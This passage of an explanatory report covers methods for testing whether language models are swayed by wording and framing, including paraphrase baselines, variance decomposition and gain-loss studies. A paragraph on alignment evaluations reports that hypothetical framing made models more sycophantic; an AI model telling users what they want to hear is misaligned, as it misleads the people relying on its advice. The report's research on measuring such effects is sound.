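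In simulations, the divergences detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. This difference in detection was greatest when the model almost always gave the same answer. When the model had answered "yes" to 99 of 100 items, two measures of agreement between original and edited answers detected no effect of any size.

### What survived the comparison in MedPerturb

MedPerturb is a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions with edits to gender and style. Its creators reported that these edits affected language models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study with the two Llama models, using four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and making the language more colourful. For each description, the models answered whether the patient could manage at home, needed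 to be seen, and needed resources such as laboratory tests.

The five measures gave 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases in total. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. These five results overlap, because they concern just two questions and several measures detected the same shift. For the question about managing at home, the share of answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with paraphrasing. Part of this difference may reflect imperfect matching, since many of the paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the colourful edits, although Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

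The gender edits showed no significant effect on either model, but with 100 descriptions the flip-rate test could detect only large differences. If the edit and the paraphrase each changed about 10% of answers independently, the edit's flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by roughly 11 points to pass the corrected threshold. The divergences are more sensitive and also showed no significant effect for gender, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

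Yang and colleagues also tried a weaker control that accounts only for randomness in the model's replies. They ran each prompt ten times and tested whether answers to the edited version differed from answers to the original by more than random reshuffling would produce. They did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Repeating the original prompt is therefore not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. Relying on repetition alone would have meant attributing 12 effects to gender or style when paraphrases could produce effects as large. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests use different statistics and that the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the change of baseline may not account for all 12.

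### Why direction matters more than the amount of change

Stable causal abstraction predicts the same answer for every wording, so sensitivity to paraphrase counts against it. That sensitivity does not favour prompt-prior reliance, because a paraphrased medicine story still suggests that X helps. Prompt-prior reliance predicts a shift towards "no" when fumes replace the medicine.

Suppose a model changes its answer on 15 of 100 items when the fumes replace the medicine, and on 14 when the prompt is only paraphrased. Of the 15 flips after the change of story, 14 go from "yes" to "no", while the paraphrase flips split evenly, seven each way. The new story therefore lowers the share of "yes" answers by 13 percentage points, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. If flips were equally likely in both directions, 14 or more out of 15 would go in the predicted direction only about once in 2,000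 experiments.

A signed regression uses the same idea with log-odds instead of flips:

change in log-odds of "yes" = β · d + noise

Here d is +1 when the edit moves the story towards suggesting "yes" and −1 when the edit moves it the opposite way. In the earlier formula for a model that uses both structure and frame, changing fumes to medicine changes f from −1 to +1, so β is twice the frame weight w_f. If w_f is 2, the log-odds change by 4.

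The test needs edits towards both "yes" and "no", because even a neutral edit can push answers one way. Yang and colleagues saw this when they repeated Q-Pain, a study of whether GPT-2 Large would refuse pain treatment to patients of different races. Adding "This patient record has been reviewed." significantly shifted the average probability of refusal in all eight demographic groups. If every edit adds a constant c to the log-odds and the framing effect is β, edits towards "yes" shift the log-odds by c + β and edits towards "no" shift them by c − β. Subtracting the second shift from the first cancels c, and half the result is β.

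The items also need to include both causal structures, because a story that suggests "no" reduces "yes" answers on both, while a story that is only hard to read does not.

Yang and colleagues found that gender had a clear effect in the expected direction in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and swapped all the gendered words. Compared with paraphrasing, making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. For a borderline biography, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Very few biographies were borderline, since the log-odds varied between them with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so their other details almost always settled the answer. The swap changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage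 points more often than paraphrasing did, and a researcher who counted only changed answers might have called that model unbiased.

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed another benchmark, DiscrimEval, which contains 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, with the person's race, gender and age stated. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a balanced decision from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the demographic signal is statistically indistinguishable from the response to paraphrasing. But the tests compared only the sizes of the changes, so they could miss a consistent shift in one direction. They would produce the same result if race moved most decisions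 towards "yes" while paraphrasing moved some up and others down by similar amounts. Distinguishing these effects would require the paraphrases' average signed shift, which the published results do not include.

Even a strong directional shift needs to be tested with more than one wording of each framing. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of replies to one prompt and 68.8% of replies to a logically equivalent one. Random variation is very unlikely to produce a difference this large over 3,280 replies. But the paper acknowledges that its interpretation depends on the fixed wording of the prompts. The large number of replies makes the estimate precise for that pair of prompts, but doesn't show how much the models' choices would shift if the same two framings were worded differently.

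To separate a framing effect from general sensitivity to wording, a test can use several paraphrases of each frame and compare the difference between frames with the spread among paraphrases. If the log-odds vary between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 1, then with five paraphrases per frame the difference between frames has a standard error of about 0.63 (the square root of 1/5 + 1/5). A difference of 4 would be unmistakable. A difference of 0.5, the size found in Bias-in-Bios, would need about 32 paraphrases per frame to reach two standard errors if the test used only one underlying problem.

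### Dividing the variation into parts

With several problems, several wordings of each and several runs of each wording, a researcher can also work out how much of the variation in answers comes from each source. The total variance is the sum of three parts:

- the variance between problems, after averaging over wordings and runs;
- the variance between wordings of the same problem, after averaging over runs;
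- the variance between runs of the same wording.

The table applies this to three invented models, using the original and reversed problems in both frames. The first four columns of numbers give the probability that the model answers "yes". The correct answer is "yes" to the original problem and "no" to the reversed one.

| Model | Original, medicine | Original, fumes | Reversed, medicine | Reversed, fumes | Problem share | Wording share | Run share |
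|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4% | 36% | 60% |

For model A, the average probability of "yes" is 0.8 on the original problem and 0.2 on the reversed one. Each is 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between problems is 0.3² = 0.09. Within each problem, the two wordings are each 0.1 from their average, so the variance between wordings is 0.1² = 0.01. A single answer that is "yes" with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which averages 0.15 over the four cells. These three variances add up to 0.25, the total variance of an answer that is "yes" half the time.

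Models B and C have the same shares, but only B's answers fit prompt-prior reliance. B answers "yes" much more often in the medicine frame, whichever structure the prompt specifies. Model C tends to answer correctly in the medicine frame and wrongly in the fumes frame, perhaps because it misreads that version of the question. Its average rate of "yes" answers is the same in both frames. A large wording share shows that the answers are unstable, but the signed comparison is needed to find out why.

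Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used this decomposition in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* to ask whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. By their definition, a model comprehends a request if its answers have the same distribution for every wording of that request and a different distribution for different requests. This definition resembles the two halves of stable causal abstraction, but it doesn't require the answers to be right.

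They put open-ended estimation questions to five models, with 12 different requests for each question and 10 paraphrases produced by translating the text through several languages and back into English. Each model answered each prompt 25 times. Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases and judged that 95% and 91% kept the original intent. The results for three of the questions show how different the balance can be:

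| Model and question | Request | Wording | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, bicycles crossing a bridge per hour at various times | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Llama 70B, daily waiting time in various settings | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma 27B, monthly hours of work in a city's planning department | 16% | 69% | 14% |

In the Gemma case, some wordings of a request about event coordination drew estimates of around 40 hours, while others drew 60 to 80 or more than 100. The translations were not meant to suggest a higher or lower number, so a paraphrase baseline should capture this kind of sensitivity.

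Across all the questions, differences between requests accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smaller Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, even relative to their response to the request. But Kunievsky and Evans warn against treating the small models' lower relative sensitivity as better comprehension, because these models gave widely scattered answers to everything, and noise can produce a low wording share.

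The shares also depend on the study's design. Choosing requests with very different answers increases the first share, and sampling with less randomness reduces the last. Kunievsky and Evans used the same prompts for every model, so their comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to standard benchmarks. They introduced changes such as typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was correct. Variation between items therefore reflects how hard the items are. Variation within items accounted for roughly half of the total variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

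Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so these figures combine the effect of wording with any randomness between runs, and they treat the figures as upper limits on the effect of wording. In the invented example, running each prompt only once would merge the last two shares, and wording would appear to explain 64% of model A's variance instead of 4%. The problem is smaller for models that give nearly the same reply every time, and Romanou and colleagues ran Claude with the randomness setting at zero.

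The within-item share of variance can also be large when the total variance is small. If a model gets 98% of answers right and its few errors fall on different items under different wordings, nearly all of its variance will be within items, but changing the wording can lower its accuracy by at most two points. Romanou and colleagues report that the commercial models did have lower total variance.

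The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the kind of edit. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy fell by 0.4 points under the most harmful paraphrase and by 6.5 under the most harmful word-level change, which inserted runs of spaces. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases and 9.3 to typing errors. For Claude, a framing effect would therefore have to be much larger to exceed a baseline made of typing errors than one made of paraphrases, so using typing errors could hide a real effect. Typing errors and stray spaces also do not suggest any particular answer. The instability that Romanou and colleagues measured is a problem for a strict claim of stable abstraction, but it is not evidence that models answer from what the story makes likely.

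## Framing tests on choices that have no single right answer

Some prompts ask a model to choose what to do rather than predict what would happen. A solver can calculate that treating everyone raises the recovery rate from 55% to 65%, but not whether a health service should prefer a certain benefit to a gamble with the same average result. A test can't measure accuracy when there is no right answer, but it can describe the same decision in two ways, with the same options, outcomes and probabilities, and compare the model's choices. This comparison depends on the two descriptions being equivalent, which is doubtful for many published tests.

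### One decision, described as gains and as losses

The standard example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and someone has to choose between two programmes:

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programme | 200 people are saved for certain | 400 people die for certain |
| Risky programme | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2-in-3 chance that nobody is | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, 2-in-3 chance that all 600 die |

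Each programme saves 200 people on average, and it is reasonable to choose either. Let u(n) stand for how good the chooser thinks it is that n people survive. The safe programme is better if

u(200) > ⅓ · u(600) + ⅔ · u(0)

Someone who values every life equally will rate the two programmes equally, while someone who especially dreads losing everyone will prefer the safe one. The formula contains only numbers of survivors and probabilities, which are the same in both wordings. Someone who judges by outcomes alone should therefore choose the same programme under both wordings, unless they rate the programmes equally and the wording breaks the tie.

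People tend to choose a safe programme when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in all six models they tested. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and worded each both ways. Each model answered every version 30 times with a single letter. In another condition, the models could first read up to four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

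| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap (points) | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

The gaps without cards are large, but these decisions are close, so even a small effect of wording can reverse the choice. A researcher can measure the effect by varying the number of people the safe programme saves. Suppose a model prefers the safe programme when it saves at least 150 people under gain wording, but only when it saves at least 300 under loss wording. The wording then shifts the model's threshold by 150 lives. A model with thresholds of 195 and 205 would also reverse its choice at 200, although the wording shifts its threshold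 by only 10 lives.

This may partly explain why the cards helped. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have made a close decision easier. Some cards also restated the outcomes in the opposite wording.

Varying the payoffs also serves the same purpose as structure-changing edits in causal tests, because it shows whether a model would pick the safe programme even if that programme saved only one person.

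All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand also describe *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models and found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but did not affect reasoning models in the configurations tested. The gaps in the table are therefore a poor guide to how models answer when they can reason first.

Even this textbook pair is not quite equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 survive, and "400 people die" to mean that at least 400 die. The safe programme would then be the better choice under the gain wording and the worse one under the loss wording, which would justify the usual pattern of choices.

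### Advice based on a chance of success or failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested a case closer to everyday use. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and asked seven models whether the person in each scenario should go ahead. One version of a scenario might give a 60% chance of success and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

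The answer differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases, but it went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse in only 0.63%, so a study that counted only complete reversals would have missed almost all of the changes. Loss wording made the advice less favourable in at least 92% of the 2,153 changes. In 1,301 of them, the model went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

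In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues repeated each prompt three times. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in about 7% of comparisons, compared with 34% for answers to different wordings. Repetition is a weaker baseline than paraphrase, but harmless rewording is unlikely to shift the advice so consistently in one direction.

It is less clear that the models were wrong to respond to the wording. Someone who mentions a 40% chance of failure, when they could have mentioned a 60% chance of success, may be especially worried about failing or may have expected better odds. A human adviser might reasonably become more cautious, since the choice of words is evidence about the person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios do not fully specify the person's preferences, and that this may justify some variation.

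### Frames that add facts or values

*Framing Matters* introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. A language model rewrote each decision in three ways. *Value-tinted narration* retells the situation to emphasize a particular value. *Temporal framing* describes one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones. *Vividness* makes one option more concrete, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

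The table shows how often three small models changed their choice, with the rate for ordinary paraphrases in brackets:

| Frame | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal framing | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The paper's headline average flip rate of 28.6% matches only Llama's overall rate. Mistral's was 21.9% and Qwen's 32.3%. Paraphrasing alone would produce much of each rate, and vividness had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

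*FRAGILE*, a conference version, adds in its abstract that the flips consistently follow the frame's intended direction. The design guarantees this for the choices themselves, because the researchers first recorded which option a model chose and then built the frame to favour the other one. With only two options, any change of choice goes the frame's way, even one caused by a paraphrase. A test of direction would also need frames that favour the model's original choice, which should produce fewer changes than a paraphrase does. The excess of flips under framing over flips under paraphrase is better evidence, and it is 15 to 26 points for value-tinted narration.

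But value-tinted narration is also hard to treat as only a change of presentation. In the paper's example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator could sensibly remove the first post and keep the second. The language model that the researchers used as a rater gave the rewrites high scores for preserving the facts, but a rewrite can keep every stated fact and still add a judgment about what matters.

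Temporal framing has a similar problem in medical triage, where Llama changed 78.8% of its choices after the framing and 42.2% after paraphrasing. Doctors in triage are supposed to treat urgent cases first, so if a description makes the consequences sound immediate for one patient and distant for another, choosing the first patient may be the right response. Across the three frames, the effect was largest where the rewriting could most easily convey relevant information, and absent where it mainly made the language livelier.

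*Framing Matters* also proposes a remedy, VALIGN, which tries to anchor a model's choices to its own values. It has three parts:

1. An instruction tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and be guided by its core values.
2. The researchers ask the model what values it uses when making decisions, record its internal state, and add a direction derived from that state while the model is choosing.
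3. They remove four directions along which the internal state responds most strongly to temporal and vivid wording.

VALIGN lowered the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. Instructing the models to be objective raised the rate to 50–53%. Random choices between two options would produce a rate of about 50%, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' choices in general rather than made them more sensitive to framing. The abstract of *FRAGILE* reports that anchoring by prompt alone does not reliably suppress the effects.

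A method that makes a model flip less often by removing its response to urgent wording may also remove its response to real urgency, so fewer flips are not necessarily an improvement. Researchers could check for this by including triage cases where one patient really does have less time and testing whether the model still changes its choice.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation looks like a safer way to build equivalent descriptions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 ethical scenarios, each with four proposals to agree or disagree with. In one scenario, a repairman can't afford surgery that may save his daughter from permanent disability, and he knows a business that would be easy to break into. The table uses the proposals from that scenario as examples, with the average rates of agreement across all 14:

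| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store to pay for the surgery | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery | 20% | 60% | 73% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store | 3% | 39% | 51% |

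Elkins and Chun count disagreement with a "should not" proposal as endorsement of the act. They report the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates among the four wordings. This difference averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for each of the two commercial groups. They conclude that the small models were "effectively endorsing robbery" when they disagreed that the family should not rob the store.

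Disagreeing with "they should not do it" does not imply agreeing with "they should do it", because a person who thinks an act is permissible but not required would disagree with both. The small models disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. Their answers may reflect a judgment that the acts were optional, a tendency to avoid prescribing anything, or simply a tendency to answer "disagree". The scoring rule counts all three as support for the act when the proposal contains "not".

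The last two proposals add another consideration, because rejecting "they should not save their daughter" can express concern for the daughter without approving of the robbery. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their wordings may differ in what they imply, for instance because "should not" suggests that someone was considering the act.

Their introduction gives a pair that is closer to equivalent, "They should do A" and "They should not refuse to do A", but the four tested wordings don't include this double negative. The pair isn't perfectly equivalent either, because people can only refuse to do something they have been asked to do. A cleaner test would ask whether the act is required, permitted or forbidden, and vary the order of the three answers.

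The measure also slightly exaggerates instability. If a model had a 50% chance of endorsing an act under every wording, random variation across 30 replies per wording would still produce an average difference of about 0.19 between its highest and lowest rates. This is close to the 0.2 limit below which Elkins and Chun call a model robust, though far below the averages they found.

### Choices that depend on what others will do

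Two descriptions of a choice with equal payoffs may not be equivalent when the outcome depends on other people. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* uses a vote in which option A is safe and option B can be fatal. In the prompt that emphasises personal survival, every living human must choose, anyone who picks A survives, and those who pick B die if less than 50% pick B. In the prompt that emphasises the group, those who picked B die if more than 50% pick A, and everyone survives if more than 50% pick B.

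Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 replies to the personal prompt and 39 of 40 to the group prompt. Llama models went from 5 of 45 to 45 of 45. Grok models went only from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40, which could be chance.

The paper includes a table meant to show that the two prompts are logically equivalent, but the prompts leave out different facts. Only the personal prompt specifies who is voting and what happens if exactly half choose B. The group prompt also omits that those who pick A survive if A wins, although most readers would assume it.

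A larger difficulty would remain even if the prompts included all these facts. B is dangerous only if most others choose A, so a sensible voter has to predict how they will vote. If everyone reads the same prompt, its wording is evidence about their votes. A Claude model that correctly predicted the replies of other Claude models would expect B to mean almost certain death under the personal prompt and to be almost perfectly safe under the group prompt. A voter could therefore reasonably change its choice in response to the wording even if its values stayed the same. Researchers could rule this out by stating in the prompt what share of the others will choose B.

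In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) used another choice that depends on what others do, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each player serves less time in prison by defecting, whatever the other does, but both serve less if both cooperate than if both defect. Ong swapped the consequences of the two actions but kept their names, so that mutual "defection" led to one year in prison each and mutual "cooperation" to three.

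This swap changes the structure while keeping the frame fixed, so it is closer to the swapped operators in programming tests than to a gain–loss rewording. No first move is uniquely correct, but the swap still allows a precise prediction because the two games are identical except that the actions have exchanged names. If a player with a stable strategy chooses "defect" in a share r of first rounds before the swap, it should choose "defect" in a share 1 − r afterwards, so the two rates should add up to 100%.

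| Prompt and model | "Defect", standard rules | "Defect", swapped rules | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game; GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't name the game; GPT-4o, answering directly | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Doesn't name the game; GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Neutral wording; GPT-4o, with reasoning | 5% | 100% | 105% |
| Neutral wording; Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0% | 90% | 90% |

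The neutral version calls the actions X and Y and replaces prison with losing money. When the prompt named the game, both models kept choosing "cooperate", and in the reasoning Ong quotes, they recommended a well-known strategy that starts by cooperating. They seem to have followed the name of the action instead of its stated consequences. Reasoning made this worse for GPT-4o in the second version, where it sometimes recognised the game and misread part of the rules.

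Expectations about the opponent complicate this result too. After the swap, "cooperate" gives the shorter sentence in a single round, whatever the other player does, so choosing it is defensible. A careful reader might also suspect a mistake in the rules. The results come from 20 runs per condition on two models from 2024, so they show that a familiar label can override stated payoffs, but not how common this is in current models.

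### Making the descriptions more nearly equivalent

The simplest remedy is to state what each description leaves out. In the disease example, both versions would say that 200 people survive and 400 die under the safe programme. They could also say who is choosing, what that person wants, and that the numbers are exact.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this by giving both the chance of success and the chance of failure, which cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as for repeated prompts. Telling the models to identify both probabilities themselves and base the advice on them cut it only to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities removes most of the difference between the prompts, so it is useful for getting consistent advice, but the lower rate shows little about whether the model can avoid being swayed by a one-sided description.

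To test whether the model has misread the problem, a researcher can ask it to fill in a table before choosing, giving the number of survivors, the number of deaths and the probability of each outcome. A program can check this table even though the choice has no single right answer. If the model enters "at least 200" survivors under gain wording and "exactly 200" under loss wording, it has interpreted the two wordings as different problems. If both tables are correct and the choices still differ, misreading is an unlikely explanation. Filling in the table may itself change the choice, so the researcher should also run the test without it.

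A third check is whether the model accepts the two descriptions as equivalent. The researcher shows them side by side in a fresh conversation and asks whether any facts could make one true and the other false. Some pairs should differ, such as "200 people are saved" and "300 people die" out of 600, to catch a model that accepts everything. The answers then help to interpret the choices:

| Accepts the descriptions as equivalent? | Makes the same choice? | Likely interpretation |
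|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A stable preference, if the choice also responds to payoffs |
| Yes | No | A framing effect by the model's own standard |
| No | No | The model may see a relevant difference, and should be asked what it is |
| No | Yes | The difference it sees doesn't affect this choice |

The studies in this section compared choices and did not report checking whether the model recognises the two descriptions as equivalent. Such a check is limited, because a model that recognises the equivalence when it sees both descriptions may not think of the other description when it sees only one.

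### Claims about a model's values

Researchers often use choices like these to describe a model's character, for example as cautious, cooperative or willing to break rules. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording, but chose the gamble in 62% of replies under loss wording. A researcher who used only the gain wording would call it strongly averse to risk. Researchers who claim that a model has a settled disposition therefore need results from several equivalent descriptions of the choice, and should report the range as well as the average.

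The same problem affects alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a small informal project in 2026, researchers applied 26 kinds of rewording to seven prompts from three such evaluations and tested 14 models. Most effects were inconsistent between models and evaluations, but presenting the prompts as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic, mainly the weaker ones. However, a hypothetical question is arguably a different request, since the user is no longer reporting a real situation. With so few prompts, the result also may not generalise.

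A change of choice also does not prove that a model has no values. People reverse their choices in the disease example even though they care whether 600 people live or die. A model might switch between two nearly equal programmes and still choose correctly under every wording when one saves far more people. In Elkins and Chun's study, endorsement varied by more than 50 points on average in scenarios about theft and collateral damage in war, but hardly at all in one about patient confidentiality. Because a disposition can be firm on one subject and weak on another, stability in one kind of decision is evidence only about that kind.

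## Testing whether an ability is missing or only unused

Suppose a model answers that solvent fumes harm the lungs, although the numbers in the prompt imply the opposite. It may be unable to work out what the numbers imply, or it may be able to but still answer from the cover story. Philosophers discuss this as the difference between competence and performance. Both possibilities produce the same wrong answers, so more items of the same kind won't distinguish them. A researcher can instead keep the items fixed and vary the *elicitation*, meaning the instructions, examples or room for reasoning used to try to bring out an ability. If the model then answers correctly, and the new elicitation did not supply the answers, the model already had the ability.

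### Keeping the items and changing the request

The items are the original and reversed problems in the medicine and fumes frames, with several sets of numbers. They should also include the invented-word version, because it is the mildest form of elicitation. A model that reliably answers the question about brells correctly, without writing out any steps, can do the calculation. If it gets the fumes item wrong with the same numbers, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

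A model that fails on brells too may need more help. The researcher can try four changes, one at a time:

| Change | Example | How it could supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Use only the figures given here, even if they contradict what you know" | It reveals that the familiar answer may be wrong |
| Worked examples | Two solved problems on other topics | They demonstrate the calculation |
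| Room to reason | "Work through the problem before you answer" | Written steps may make possible a calculation that the model can't do without them |
| Less misleading evidence | Leave out the recovery rates of takers and non-takers | Only the evidence for the right answer remains |

The last change assumes that the prompt had stated those rates (50% and 70%), which are true but not needed. Each change also needs a control of similar length that should make no difference, such as adding an instruction about layout or removing a sentence about the clinic's opening hours.

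The additive formula for a model that uses both structure and frame shows what to look for. Take the earlier model with a structure weight of 1 and a frame weight of 2, and suppose that a new instruction changes one or both weights:

| Effect of the instruction | w_s | w_f | Congruent items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| The frame loses its influence | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
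| The structure gains influence | 3 | 2 | 99% | 73% |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| The model turns against the frame | 1 | −2 | 27% | 95% |

In the last row, the model treats the instruction as a sign that the expected answer is wrong, so it leans towards the opposite one. Its results on conflict items match those of the best outcome, in the row above, so congruent items are needed to tell the two apart. Congruent items also separate the second row from the third, which have the same accuracy on conflict items even though only the third model makes more use of the numbers.

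If none of the changes helps, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may lack the ability or the researcher may not have found the request that brings it out.

### When a hint does the work

Some hints reveal more of the solution than others. The hint "Severe illness affects both who takes the medicine and who recovers" identifies the confounder, so a right answer afterwards shows only that the model can adjust for a confounder it has been told about. The hint "Average the recovery rates over severity, weighting each level by its share of all patients" also supplies the method, so the model only has to do four multiplications and two additions.

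One way to detect this is to use the same hint or worked examples on a problem where the method they teach gives the wrong answer. In the version where the medicine causes low blood pressure, no confounder remains, and the right comparison is 0.50 with treatment against 0.70 without. A model that has only picked up the method will average over blood pressure, get 0.65 and 0.55, and answer that the medicine helps, while one that has worked out the causal structure will not average.

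Scoring can also hide an ability. Some tests ask for a formula instead of a yes or no, and the same quantity can have several correct formulas. In the medicine problem, P(Y | do(X), Z) is the chance of recovery for a patient of a given severity if someone makes her take the medicine. It equals P(Y | X, Z), the chance for a patient of the same severity who takes it without being made to, because severity is the only confounder. A program that only checks whether the answer's text matches the answer key would accept one formula and reject the other.

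He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, wrote a program that checks whether the rules of causal inference can turn a model's formula into the reference formula, given a causal graph. Scoring answers to CLadder questions this way raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy from 58% to 94% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 57% to 73%. Two other small models, which already wrote their formulas in the expected form, gained only 2 and 4 points. The method allows the graph to come from the model's own reply, and a formula can be valid for a graph that misdescribes the problem, so some of the newly accepted answers may deserve less credit.

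The program can also prompt a model again with a description of what looks wrong with its formula, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 73% to 93%. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. A control that prompted the model again without a diagnosis would measure that part.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The instruction is the easiest of the four changes to make, but one experiment shows that its effects can be uneven. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 three tasks that have a definite answer but on which the model can be biased towards common answers. The first was to count a row of identical letters. The model did well when the count was a multiple of ten and got most other lengths wrong every time. The second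 task was a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the third was to form a word from the first letters of other words. The model did better on these two tasks when the answer was a common word.

They then added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, and updated either the whole network or a single layer.

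| | Counting | Cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction improved performance on counting and first letters, which is good evidence of an unused ability. It doesn't give the number of letters, and avoiding the familiar answer would not help much, since a model that avoids 40 still has to find 43. On a yes/no causal question, however, a model can get every conflict item right just by avoiding the familiar answer. The small gain on the cipher could be due to chance.

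Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it might teach the model the task, so Zhang and colleagues tested only on answers that had never appeared in training. A model that counts 43 letters correctly can't have memorised 43 from the training examples. This precaution mattered because a simple classifier they trained to read the answers from the model's internal state did well on a random split of the data but fell to nearly 0% when the test answers were new.

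Fine-tuning could still have taught the model a new method, even though the answers were new. Taking the first letter of each word follows the same rule every time, and the model saw 2,000 to 8,000 examples 50 times each. Zhang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning helped much less on two tasks where no answer is especially familiar, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. That supports their reading, but multiplication may also be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

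For causal problems, a stricter split would withhold whole causal structures from training. A researcher could fine-tune on problems with a confounder and test on problems where the third variable is an effect of the treatment. A model that had learned only to average over the third variable would fail.

### Removing the misleading evidence

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models from scratch to test the fourth change. The models used 41 symbols instead of ordinary language, and most had 25.7 million parameters. Each problem described an artificial world with 5 to 12 variables. As in the original medicine problem, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated in the 50 test worlds, although raising X raised Y.

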